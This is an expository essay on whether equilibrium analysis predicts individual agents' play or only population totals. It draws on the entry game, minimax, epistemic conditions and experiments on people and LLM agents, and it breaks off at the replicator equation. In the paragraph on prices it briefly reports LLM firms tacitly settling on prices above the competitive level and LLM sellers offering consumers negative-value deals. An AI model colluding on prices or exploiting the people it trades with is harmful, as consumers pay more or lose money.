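# Does equilibrium analysis of multi-agent AI systems describe individual agents or only populations?

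## What an equilibrium is and what it might describe

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one agent's action depends on what other agents do. The standard way to predict behaviour in these situations is to look for an equilibrium, a state in which no agent gains by changing only its own behaviour. Economists use this method to analyse markets, auctions and traffic, and researchers now also apply it to LLM agents, which are software agents whose actions a large language model chooses. In some games, however, the participants' combined behaviour matches the prediction almost exactly while the individual participants do something else. People then disagree about what the equilibrium describes.

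### Games, strategies and best responses

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player, which assigns a number to every combination of strategies. The number represents how much that player values the result. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Game Theory* opens with two hunters who have lost sight of each other. Each can keep hunting a stag, which takes two people, or hunt a hare instead. If both hunt the stag, each gets a payoff of 2. A hunter who goes for a hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0.

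A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A hunter's best response is to hunt the stag if the other hunter does, and to hunt a hare if the other hunts a hare. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by deviating alone. The hunters' game has two equilibria in which each hunter makes a definite choice: both hunt the stag, which both prefer, or both hunt hares.

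In *The Nash equilibrium*, Holt and Roth (2004) test for an equilibrium by asking whether any player would want to reconsider if all players announced their strategies at the same time. The test doesn't specify how the players arrived at their strategies or whether they reasoned at all, so Holt and Roth list several things an equilibrium can be. It can be advice that stays good for each player when everyone follows it, or the conclusion that perfectly rational players would reach unaided. It can also be the resting point of a process in which individuals keep adjusting to one another, or an agreement that needs no outside enforcement. Only the perfectly rational players have to calculate anything.

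Some games have no equilibrium in which every player makes a definite choice, called a pure strategy. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so the loser would always have done better by switching. But players can also use a mixed strategy, which picks among actions with fixed probabilities. If both players toss fair coins, neither can improve their chances of winning by changing strategy. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. He also proved that if the players are interchangeable, there is an equilibrium in which they all use the same strategy.

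Nash's paper also contains a condition that makes mixed equilibria easy to calculate. In equilibrium, a player gives positive probability only to actions that are themselves best responses. A player who mixes between two actions must therefore expect the same payoff from both. Every mixture of the two then gives the same expected payoff, so the player has no reason of its own to use the equilibrium probabilities rather than any others.

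Real agents may be unable to work out an equilibrium. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, wanted the definition of rational behaviour to include the chooser's own limits, including the simplifications it makes so that its picture of the situation fits its computing capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Bounded Rationality* uses the term for a wide family of accounts that depart from perfect rationality. Here it means choice by agents with limited information, computation or foresight. Such agents often follow a decision rule, or heuristic, which is a simple procedure that turns what the agent has seen into an action, such as "repeat the last action that earned a reward". That rule doesn't refer to an equilibrium or to other players, yet a crowd of agents following simple rules sometimes produces the equilibrium total.

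### The entry game

The entry game is a simple example of the difficulty. N agents decide simultaneously and independently whether to enter or stay out. Staying out pays a fixed amount v. Entering pays v + r(c - m), where m is the number of agents who enter (including the agent itself), c is the capacity, and r is the positive amount by which each further entrant lowers the payoff. Entering pays more than staying out when m is below c. Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, intend the game to cover any activity that gets worse as more people take it up, such as entering a market, going to a bar or driving on a road.

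Suppose first that each agent either enters for certain or stays out for certain, and that m agents enter. An entrant has no reason to leave if v + r(c - m) is at least v, which requires m ≤ c. An agent outside has no reason to enter if doing so, which would raise the number of entrants to m + 1, would give it at most v. This requires m + 1 ≥ c. In a pure equilibrium, the number of entrants is therefore between c - 1 and c, inclusive. Both c - 1 and c are possible if c is a whole number; otherwise only one whole number lies in that range.

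When N = 20 and c = 8.5, exactly 8 agents enter and 12 stay out in any pure equilibrium. The game does not determine which 8 enter. There are 125,970 ways to pick 8 agents from 20, so there are 125,970 pure equilibria. An outcome in which some agents always enter and the rest never do is called sorting.

Now suppose that all agents mix, each entering with the same probability p. By Nash's condition each must expect the same from entering as from staying out. An agent that enters expects (N - 1)p of the others to enter too, so it expects 1 + (N - 1)p entrants in all. The two payoffs are equal when that number equals the capacity:

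1 + (N - 1)p = c, and so p = (c - 1)/(N - 1).

With 20 agents and a capacity of 8.5, p is 7.5/19, or 0.395. Multiplying by 20 gives 7.9 entrants on average.

There are also hybrid equilibria, described by Duffy and Hopkins, in which j agents always enter, k never do, and each remaining agent enters with probability (c - 1 - j)/(N - j - k - 1). If 4 of the 20 agents always enter and 8 never do, each of the other 8 enters with probability 3.5/7 = 1/2, and the expected number of entrants is 4 + 4 = 8.

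| N = 20, c = 8.5 | All 20 agents mix | 4 enter, 8 stay out, 8 toss a coin | 8 enter, 12 stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of entrants | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8 |
| Share of rounds with exactly 8 entrants | 18% | 27% | 100% |
| How often an agent changes its action from one round to the next | 48% of the time | 50% for the coin-tossers, never for the rest | never |
| Average payoff per agent | v | v + 0.1r | v + 0.2r |

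The top row hardly varies because, as Duffy and Hopkins point out, the expected number of entrants lies between c - 1 and c in every equilibrium of the game. An average of about 8 entrants is therefore consistent with all of them. When all agents mix independently, the number of entrants has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so an observer who saw only the average would need well over a thousand rounds to tell 7.9 from 8. Correlation among the agents, for instance because they run on the same model, could increase the standard deviation without changing the average.

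The other rows are somewhat more informative. Someone who sees the total for every round can soon tell a constant 8 from a total that varies. But a constant 8 does not prove sorting. Twenty agents taking turns, eight at a time, on a rota would produce the same total, even though every agent would keep moving in and out. Finding out what the agents are doing requires tracking each agent's choices across rounds.

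### Two levels of prediction

An individual-level prediction is a claim about what a particular agent does, including how its choices vary over time, such as "Agent 7 enters in about 39 per cent of rounds, with no pattern from one round to the next". A population-level prediction is a claim about averages, frequencies or totals over many agents or rounds, such as "about 8 of the 20 enter". The population-level prediction follows if every agent plays its mixed-equilibrium strategy, but it can also hold when they don't.

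Experiments with people show the gap plainly. Rapoport and colleagues (1998), in *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games*, had large groups play entry games in which the capacity changed from round to round. The Nash equilibrium organised the aggregate behaviour extremely well, in their account, while individuals differed substantially and went on differing with practice. Duffy and Hopkins looked back over this and other experiments and found no evidence that repeated play had brought people to any Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed, even though average entry looked remarkably like equilibrium play. (Their own experiment, with 100 rounds of an unchanging game, came out differently when players could see what everyone else had chosen.)

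The same thing can happen in theory. In the El Farol bar problem, a relative of the entry game, people want to go to a bar only if it is not too crowded. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) cites a result that under rapid learning without communication, attendance can be provably chaotic and still match the equilibrium on average. The average would then fail to predict attendance on most nights.

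Some models define equilibrium only at the population level. In *Neural Mean-Field Games* (2025), the bar problem reaches equilibrium when the mean probability of going converges to the crowding threshold. If the threshold is 60 per cent, a town where everyone goes with probability 0.6 meets that condition, and so does a town where six people in ten go every night and the other four never go. This definition works for studying crowding, but it can't be used to predict whether a given resident will go on a given night.

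### Why the difference matters for AI agents

Researchers use equilibrium models to forecast how groups of AI agents will affect prices, congestion and cooperation, and also to predict how a given agent will act. Aggregate data can support forecasts of aggregate outcomes, but a claim about one agent requires a record of that agent's choices in each round, preferably against more than one kind of opponent.

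Congestion is the closest case to the entry game. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) let three or four LLM agents decide each round whether to request a unit of a limited resource, such as energy, bandwidth or computing power. Their benchmark was agents that request at random, with probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. Such agents would overload the system in 25.9 per cent of rounds with three agents and one unit, and in 31.25 per cent with four agents and two units. Overload among the LLM agents reached 53.8 per cent with smaller models and 72.5 per cent with larger ones, though the runs also differed in other ways. An operator worried about blackouts needs little more than these overload rates.

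Mori and Johnson also sorted their 154 agents by behaviour into aggressive, conservative and opportunistic types, and found that none of these types resembled the benchmark agent, which randomises steadily. This finding is about individuals and could not have come from totals alone. It is the weaker of the two findings because many of the agents had received personality prompts, such as "cautious" or "contrarian", and Mori and Johnson concede that the types may partly reflect the wording of those prompts.

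*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which LLM travellers chose between two routes for 20 days and reached equal travel times on both, which is the equilibrium of traffic theory. Equal travel times are a property of the overall flow, and they can occur whether individual travellers switch routes every morning or never switch. A navigation company therefore could not use them to predict how its own agent would react to a road closure.

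The evidence on prices is mixed. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), where firms compete by choosing how much to produce, an LLM firm gradually reached the equilibrium when its opponent always played it. Prices also came close to the equilibrium level when the opponent was a program that played best responses. But two LLM firms facing each other settled on prices above the competitive level, so a test against either of the other opponents would have predicted that market poorly. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports a failure at the level of the whole market. In double auctions, where buyers and sellers both make offers, LLM agents converged on the competitive equilibrium less well than people do. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), the failure starts with the individual seller. Sellers running on GPT-5.1 ignored the incentives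 that their own markups created and regularly offered consumers deals with a negative expected value, and in one-shot trade without liability rules the market broke down.

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, ran groups of ten identical LLM agents and varied how much of the others' past choices each agent could see. In a public-goods game, where each agent is tempted to let the others contribute, the group did best when agents could not see what any particular other agent had done. Group results are enough to answer their question, which is about the group's welfare, at least for the single small model they used.

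In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) changed the instructions instead. Their agents bid for shares of a resource. In the two-agent version, each agent bids 0.5 at equilibrium and receives a net payoff of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each would receive 0.9. Agents instructed to maximise their payoff in the current round converged on the equilibrium. Agents given a longer horizon and a hint about the gains from bidding low cut their bids together and approached the best joint result. The hint recommended low bids and described how to punish an opponent who did not go along, so the experiment is weak evidence that LLM agents are cooperative by nature. It is rather good evidence that we cannot say what an agent will do in a game without specifying its prompt.

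### What the model might be about

On one view, an equilibrium describes each agent's own play, because agents reason or learn their way to best responses. On another, it describes how often each action is played in a population, whose members need not individually play the equilibrium strategy. Nash proposed an interpretation of this kind. Some theorists keep the equilibrium but change the agents in it. In a quantal response equilibrium, agents choose better actions more often, but not always, and the resulting choice frequencies are mutually consistent. Others would start from the agents' decision rules instead of equilibrium, and use those rules to explain any match between aggregate behavior and the equilibrium. Another view, specific to AI, is that the real players are the people and firms who select, train and prompt the agents, so the equilibrium should be sought among their choices.

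## The view that equilibrium describes each agent's own play

On the simplest reading of a Nash equilibrium, each agent plays its own equilibrium strategy. If that strategy is to show heads with probability one half, the agent itself should randomize that way. This reading is most plausible in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because each player has a reason to use its equilibrium strategy whether or not the opponent does.

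### Why a player would choose the equilibrium

The reason is the minimax rule, which von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed for zero-sum games. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, each player assumes the opponent will try to take as much as possible, finds the worst payoff of each strategy, and picks the strategy whose worst payoff is highest. In one of the article's examples, the row player's three strategies have worst payoffs of 1, 5 and 3, so the row player picks the second. The column player, who wants to keep the row player's payoff down, can hold it to 5 by the same kind of reasoning. Neither can do better by switching alone, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. Game theorists call the payoff of 5 the value of the game.

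In matching pennies, any definite choice loses to an opponent who foresees it, while choosing by a fair coin flip guarantees an expected payoff of zero against any opponent. This gives a player a reason to keep to the equilibrium probabilities. Other mixtures do as well only while the opponent keeps to its own equilibrium strategy, and an opponent who notices that a player shows heads 60 per cent of the time can gain by abandoning that strategy.

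In a two-player zero-sum game, a player's exploitability is the value of the game to that player minus the player's expected payoff against an opponent who knows its strategy and plays the best response. Suppose the winner of each round of matching pennies takes 1 from the loser. If a player shows heads with probability p, the best response wins |2p - 1| per round on average, which is 0.2 when p is 0.6 and zero when p is one half. A strategy has zero exploitability exactly when it is an equilibrium strategy.

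The strongest argument for applying the individual reading to AI is that developers can build a program to have low exploitability, meaning that even a perfect opponent would win little from it on average. Bowling and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, did so for a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Their program, Cepheus, played against itself and kept shifting probability towards the actions that would have earned more at each decision. They calculated its exploitability as 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. This result describes one program, and they established it by examining its strategy directly.

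The guarantee does not carry over to games like the entry game, where an agent can be sure of getting at least v only by staying out. If all 20 agents stayed out to be safe, any one of them would have done better by entering.

### What the players must know

Where safety doesn't settle the matter, the case for individual equilibrium play has to rest on reasoning. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) worked out what players need to know about each other to reach equilibrium. In their terms, a player is rational if it maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs, and knowing something means assigning it probability 1. They start with an easy case, in which all players are rational, know their own payoffs and know what the others will choose. Their choices then form a Nash equilibrium, because each is a best response to the rest.

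Players seldom know each other's choices in advance, so Aumann and Brandenburger's main results concern conjectures, the probabilities that each player assigns to the others' actions. Each player is assumed to pick a definite action rather than randomise, and the probabilities in a mixed strategy describe what the other players expect that action to be.

In the two-player case, Aumann and Brandenburger call the players Rowena and Colin and assume that each knows both payoff functions, knows that the other is rational, and knows the other's conjecture. The two conjectures then form a Nash equilibrium. Because Colin knows that Rowena is rational, what her payoffs are and what she expects of him, any action he thinks she might choose must be a best response to what she expects. The same reasoning applies to Rowena's conjecture about Colin. Each conjecture therefore gives positive probability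 only to best responses to the other, which is Nash's condition for an equilibrium.

With three or more players, two of them may hold different conjectures about the third, and the conditions for equilibrium become much stronger. Payoffs and rationality must still be mutual knowledge, meaning that every player knows them. The conjectures must be common knowledge, which means that everybody knows them, everybody knows that everybody knows them, and so on without end. The players must also share a common prior, so that their probabilities differ only because their information differs. Under these conditions, all the others hold the same conjecture about each player, and these shared conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

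Aumann and Brandenburger show by example that weaker conditions don't guarantee an equilibrium. Rowena and Colin play matching pennies while a third player, Matt, chooses between a sure payoff of 2 and a bet that pays 3 if their coins match and nothing otherwise. If Rowena's and Colin's choices are independent, the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt should take the 2. But suppose his information leads him to think the coins will match with probability 3/4. The bet is then worth 2.25, and he takes it. Everyone agrees that each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, everyone is rational, and each player knows the others' conjectures. The conjectures still aren't an equilibrium, because they are not common knowledge and Matt treats the coins as linked even though they look independent.

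These theorems put the players' expectations in equilibrium but leave open what the players do, so they support a narrower claim than the one they are sometimes used for. Rowena could show heads every time and still satisfy the conditions, as long as Colin continued to think heads and tails equally likely. To predict how often she shows heads, we also have to assume that Colin's expectations follow her behaviour. That is plausible if he can watch her for many rounds, and much less so if they meet once.

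Aumann and Brandenburger give an example of how real players might meet the conditions, though they don't want to make too much of it. A car buyer knows what statistics the salesman has on how customers bargain, so she knows what he expects of her. A developer could arrange something similar for two AI agents by giving each one both agents' payoff functions and a record of how such agents usually behave. Each agent would still have to be rational and know that the other is.

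*Rationality and knowledge in game theory* concludes that this kind of justification for Nash equilibrium is unsatisfactory, partly because of doubts about the common prior. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* objects that firms, individuals and decision-makers in arms races have limited powers of reasoning and often hold conflicting beliefs, and that when a game has several equilibria, the theory doesn't specify which one rational agents will choose. Both objections are serious for an entry game with 20 agents and 125,970 pure equilibria. But *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* accepts, in a discussion below the essay, that the failures of simple learners are no evidence against the claim that highly rational agents would play an equilibrium. Testing that claim requires agents that might plausibly be rational.

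### What the view predicts for one player

In zero-sum games, equilibrium predictions are precise enough to test on a single player. Barry O'Neill's card game is the standard example. Two players each have a joker, an ace, a two and a three, and both show one card at the same time. The first player wins if both show jokers or if they show two different non-joker cards. Otherwise the second player wins.

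Suppose the second player shows the joker with probability q and divides the remaining probability equally among the other three cards. The first player then wins with probability q by showing the joker, and 2(1 - q)/3 by showing any other card. These probabilities are equal when q = 0.4. A similar calculation gives the first player the same probabilities, so in equilibrium both show the joker 40 per cent of the time and each of the other cards 20 per cent of the time, and the first player wins 40 per cent of rounds. Because a round can only be won or lost, the prediction doesn't depend on how much the players value different sums of money.

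Over many rounds, a first player who follows the equilibrium strategy should show the joker about 40 per cent of the time. If the opponent also follows its equilibrium strategy, the first player should win at the same rate with each card. The first player's choices should also be independent of earlier rounds.

The last prediction follows from the opponent's ability to remember. Suppose that after some sequence of rounds the first player departs from the equilibrium probabilities. An opponent who knew this could win more than 60 per cent of the time in the next round and then return to the equilibrium mix, which holds the first player to 40 per cent in every later round. The first player would have done better to use the equilibrium probabilities after that sequence. This applies to every sequence, so the probabilities must always be the same.

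Equal win rates are weaker evidence about a player than they appear, because they depend largely on the opponent's play. If the second player shows the joker exactly 40 per cent of the time, and unpredictably, the first player will win 40 per cent of rounds with every card, however badly it mixes them.

### Tests on people

In *Nonmetric test of the minimax theory of two-person zerosum games* (O'Neill, 1987), 25 pairs of people each played the card game 105 times. On average, players used the cards and won rounds almost exactly as often as the theory predicts. But individuals differed from one another more than chance would explain. If everyone had shown the joker independently with probability 0.4, about 95 per cent of players would have shown it in between 31 and 49 per cent of rounds.

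Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, reanalyzed O'Neill's data and found less support for the theory than he had. Players' choices depended strongly on their own earlier choices, and several players also responded to their opponents' past moves. Players did not move closer to the prediction with experience. Brown and Rosenthal interpret this to mean that the players did not believe their opponents were following the minimax strategy. If that is right, the players may have been reasoning sensibly, and the condition that failed was the one about their conjectures.

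Students playing for small sums in a laboratory may be the wrong people to test. Professional athletes play zero-sum games for a living, and Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, cites studies of tennis and football in which they come closer to equilibrium. In tennis, the server chooses between the receiver's left and right, and the receiver tries to guess which. In *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, Walker and Wooders (2001) studied ten matches between leading men. They divided the data into 40 cases, each with one player serving to one side of the court, and found that servers won about equally often in both directions. However, the serves were not independent, because players changed direction too often for a random sequence, although much less so than laboratory subjects.

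Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, got a cleaner result from 1,417 penalty kicks. He examined the 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers with the most data. Their success rates were statistically the same whichever side they chose, and their choices showed no dependence on earlier ones. This is the best evidence that some people play a mixed equilibrium individually. However, it is easier for penalty takers than for tennis servers to avoid reacting to their last choice, because weeks can pass between kicks.

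It is unclear whether this skill carries over to other games. Palacios-Huerta and Volij later reported that professional footballers also played close to equilibrium in laboratory card games. But Levitt, List and Reiley (2010), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, found little sign that professional experience helped footballers, poker players and bridge players in the laboratory. Players may learn to randomise only in the particular task they practise, such as a goalkeeper choosing which way to dive.

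*Nash at Wimbledon*, by Gauriot, Page and Wooders, uses the largest of these data sets, about half a million tennis serves. Their test includes a random draw, so repeating it on the same data gives a range of p-values. For men's second serves, almost none of the p-values fell below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. For women, 44.9 per cent fell below it on first serves and 16.0 per cent on second serves. Gauriot, Page and Wooders also applied the test to data from O'Neill's experiment, and the women's play fitted the theory far better than that of O'Neill's subjects. In a sample of more than 150,000 women's serves, even quite small departures from equilibrium would show up, so a rejection here means less than it would in a small experiment.

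These studies support the view that equilibrium describes each agent's own play when the agents are specialists at their own game, but they give it little support for people in general. O'Neill's averages alone would not have shown this.

### LLM agents that state the equilibrium and play something else

An experimenter can put the same question to the same language model hundreds of times, so one model's play is easier to study than one person's. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors is a poor test, because the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, and an agent that picked at random without looking at the payoffs would do the same. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes a tournament between six LLMs with payoffs altered so that the equilibrium is a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors. An agent that picked each move equally often would no longer match the equilibrium.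 Each pairing played 50 rounds, but the proportions of rock, paper and scissors can't show whether the moves followed a pattern.

Foster's experiment is the most informative test of 2026 models. It covers three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning). None of the commercial models is its maker's flagship. To play a mixed equilibrium, an agent must select the right probabilities and then make choices that follow them, and Foster separates these two steps.

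To test selection, Foster used a version of matching pennies from Goeree and Holt's (2001) experiments with people. The row player chooses Top or Bottom and the column player chooses Left or Right. The payoffs below are in units of a base prize, with the row player's first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

If the column player plays Left with probability q, the row player expects kq + (1 - q) from Top and q + 2(1 - q) from Bottom. These are equal when q = 1/k. The column player's payoffs don't involve k, so the same method gives a probability of one half for Top whatever k is. Raising the row player's prize for Top should therefore change the column player's behaviour but not the row player's. People do not conform to this prediction. When k was 8, Goeree and Holt's subjects chose Top 96 per cent of the time.

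Foster's models behaved much like them. When k was 8 and the models could reason before answering, each of the six chose Top in 95 to 99.7 per cent of its replies. In the column role, most of them chose Left less often when k rose from 2 to 4, as they should, but barely changed their play when it rose to 8.

Foster read 68 of the replies. In all the sampled replies from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, and all those from Haiku in the column role, the model computed the equilibrium probabilities correctly and then argued for one definite action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium but had to pick one, and it picked Top. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) found the same pattern in an earlier generation of models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 could all work out the right strategy in a similar game but failed to carry it out. The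 prompt told these models to pick one strategy at the end, which may have encouraged them to treat the question as having one right answer.

In Foster's experiment at k = 2, both players' equilibrium probabilities are one half, and the pooled choices of every reasoning model in the row role came out at about one half. But Gemma 4 chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 of its replies, and the other models did so nearly every time. The pooled figure was one half only because Foster listed Top first in half of the prompts and Bottom first in the other half. A population of such agents would match the equilibrium frequency, even though anyone who had seen an agent's prompt could predict its choice.

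To test whether models can follow probabilities they are given, Foster dropped the game and told them to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. Without a tool, none of the six models did this reliably. With reasoning, Haiku and Gemini chose the likelier letter every time the probabilities were unequal, even when they were 2/3 and 1/3, and Luna chose the less likely letter in only 6 of 960 replies. Reasoning raised Qwen3.8's average error from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points.

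Seeing their earlier choices did not solve the problem either. Foster had the models make ten decisions in a row with a record of what they had already chosen. When the target was one half, five of the six got close to that frequency, but their choices were not independent. They switched letters in 80 to 99 per cent of consecutive decisions, whereas independent choices would switch about half the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, which would happen by chance in about 12 of them.

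For a single person, choosing Top every time in a game that, according to the prompt, will happen only once need not be a mistake. On Aumann and Brandenburger's account, a definite choice is compatible with equilibrium as long as the opponent cannot predict it, and the privacy of a person's deliberations helps to keep it unpredictable. But a language model's opponent can put the same game to another copy of the model and see what it does. Foster makes the related point about delegation that experience against one agent could help an opponent to exploit others that use the same model with comparable prompts. An LLM agent therefore has more need to randomise than a person in the same position, but these agents mostly did not randomise.

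### Repeated games and the wording of prompts

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested older models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, in two-player games that lasted ten rounds. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated. When the players know which round is the last, the equilibrium is to defect throughout. (There is no point in cooperating in the last round, so there is nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the start.)

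GPT-4 looked like an equilibrium player in some of these games. Once an opponent had defected, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, even if the opponent cooperated in every later round. But GPT-4 had started by cooperating, which the equilibrium rules out, and in further experiments it did not change its behaviour in the last round. Akata and colleagues suggest that it may be unable to reason backwards from the end. Its later defections matched the equilibrium prediction, but the reasons for them probably had little to do with the equilibrium.

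The other main game was the Battle of the Sexes, in which the players want to choose the same activity but prefer different ones. A player scores 10 points for matching on its favourite, 7 for matching on the other activity, and none for failing to match. People often take turns. When its partner alternated between the two activities, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so it matched in only half of the ten rounds and scored 50 points. It would have scored 85 by following the partner's pattern.

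Akata and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's next move. Its predictions were correct from round 5 on when it was playing, and from round 3 when it was only watching the game. GPT-4 did not act on these predictions, so the condition that failed was rationality in Aumann and Brandenburger's sense. When the prompt was changed so that GPT-4 had to predict the partner's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate from round 5.

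The effect of a prompt's wording varies a good deal between models. GPT-4 still refused to forgive after changes to the order and names of the options, the units of payment and the story around the game, but it forgave when the prompt mentioned that the other player might make mistakes. Foster found much larger effects of labels when the models answered without reasoning. Nemotron chose an action 48 percentage points more often when the action was labelled Z than when it was labelled W, although the labels had no bearing on the payoffs.

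Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, traced a similar effect inside a model. They tested two Llama-3 and two Qwen2.5 models, all already old by 2026, over 50 rounds. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with actions named "Cooperate" and "Defect", the three larger models cooperated in every round when they answered without reasoning, but Llama-3-70B defected in almost every round when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. The tendency to cooperate went away when neutral labels replaced the action names.

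In the smallest model, Llama-3-8B, the researchers found a single direction in the model's internal activity that controlled the choice. By adjusting its strength, they could move the model smoothly from certain defection to near-certain cooperation. They conclude that equilibrium play is suppressed by a response to particular words rather than by a lack of competence. Their results only partly support this, because the models showed limited competence even without those words. On 48 randomly generated games with neutral labels, the best of the four models came close to an equilibrium in 42 per cent of games and the worst in none.

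Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's matching-pennies results show O'Neill's problem more sharply. They measure the distance between the frequencies of the players' actions and the nearest equilibrium, where zero is a perfect match. The three larger models scored between 0.00 and 0.06 when they answered without reasoning, mostly because they alternated between heads and tails at high rates. In some further runs, with the randomness in the models' output turned off, one player won every round while the distance was exactly zero. Play in these runs matched the equilibrium frequencies but followed a pattern that an opponent could have exploited to win every round.

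### Tools, training and prescribed strategies

Defenders of the individual reading can reply that a language model should be tested with an outside source of randomness, since people use such sources too. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) describes a human player in a game based on an old Chinese story about horse racing, where the equilibrium is to send out the remaining horses in random order. After several rounds the player began using prime numbers to pick the horses, and the results evened out. The paper therefore separates the decision to randomise from the means of doing it, and only the decision calls for strategic judgement.

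Foster gave all six models access to a random-number generator. This nearly solved the problem in the task with stated probabilities. Haiku's average error fell from 16.8 to 2.1 percentage points and Gemma 4's from 17.6 to 0.9, which is about as close as perfect randomisation would get in samples of that size. In the game, where using the generator was optional, the results were much more uneven.

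| Model, with a random-number generator available | Share of game decisions in which it used the generator | Average error in its choice frequencies (percentage points) | Could an informed opponent profit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | nearly all | 2.2 | no clear gain |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% when k was 4 or 8 | 4.8 | no clear gain |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% when k was 4 or 8 | 5.4 | yes |
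| Qwen3.8 27B | 62% when k was 4 or 8 | 8.5 | yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% when k was 8 | 12.0 | yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7% when k was 4 or 8 | 19.1 | yes |

Gemma 4 and Gemini used the generator in almost every decision when k was 2 but largely stopped as the row player's prize rose. To estimate exploitability, Foster used half of each model's replies to find an opponent's best response and the other half to measure what that response would earn. Against the four models in the lower rows of the table, the opponent earned about 4 to 14 per cent more than its equilibrium payoff. Using the generator isn't enough to play well, since Nemotron drew a random number in nearly every decision and still played the column role badly.

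These results make the individual reading quite reasonable for Haiku with a generator, at least in this one game, but count against it for Gemma 4 with the same generator and instructions. Anyone building an equilibrium model of "LLM agents" would have to specify which LLM and which tools. Foster advises people delegating such a decision to prescribe the probabilities, when they are known, and to supply the generator. That would probably work, but the person would then have done the strategic reasoning, and the agent would only carry it out.

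In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, an LLM reviews each day's travel and selects routes to use more, and a fixed formula then adjusts the route probabilities in steps that shrink over time. On three road networks, this method came close to the traffic equilibrium, whereas versions that left the whole decision to the LLM remained unstable. This is good evidence that applying a simple rule to a model's output can steady its behaviour, but poor evidence about individual travellers, because each LLM agent stands for a whole group and its mixed strategy represents the share of the group on each route.

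Training an agent directly on a game, as Bowling and colleagues did with poker, is the most convincing way to make the individual reading true. It works so well for poker partly because equilibrium strategies in a two-player zero-sum game are interchangeable, meaning that if the two players have each computed a different equilibrium, their strategies still form an equilibrium together. Equilibrium strategies in the entry game are not interchangeable. If 20 developers each trained an agent, without coordinating, to play its part in some pure equilibrium, each agent might play its part flawlessly, but the parts would come from different equilibria, and anywhere from none to 20 of the agents could enter.

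## The view that equilibrium describes a population, not its members

Every pure equilibrium of the 20-agent entry game has eight entrants, so a theory can predict that number without identifying which agents enter. On the population view, the equilibrium describes only the number of entrants, and the individual agents may be randomising, following habits or guessing.

### Mass action

Nash himself proposed this reading, which he called the "mass-action" interpretation, in his 1950 doctoral thesis, but he left it out of the paper he published a year later. In the passage that *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* quotes, participants only have to gather evidence from experience about how well each of their pure strategies works. They don't have to know the whole structure of the game, or be able or willing to reason through it.

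Nash imagined a population of participants for each position in the game. In matching pennies, one population would play the side that wins when the coins match, and another the side that wins when they differ. In each round, a randomly chosen member of one population plays a randomly chosen member of the other. He also assumed that each pure strategy has a stable average frequency in its population.

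Suppose 60 per cent of the second population show heads. Because the pairing is random, a member of the first population who shows heads wins 60 per cent of the time, and one who shows tails wins 40 per cent. People who learn this from experience will stop showing tails, so the first population's frequencies can't be stable while some members still show tails. Frequencies can be stable only if every strategy in use does at least as well on average as any other available strategy, which is Nash's condition for an equilibrium. On this view, "heads with probability one half" means that half the population shows heads.

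An indifferent player has no reason of its own to use the equilibrium probabilities, but under mass action no player has to. The shares of the population choosing each action stay where they are because a change in them would give one action a higher payoff than the other, and some members would then switch. Nash expected the result to be only approximate, since people's information and the stability of the frequencies would both be imperfect.

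### The replicator equation and Hawk-Dove

Mass action describes where a population comes to rest but not how it gets there. The standard model of the path is the replicator equation, in which strategies that earn more than the average spread and those that earn less decline:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ - π̄)

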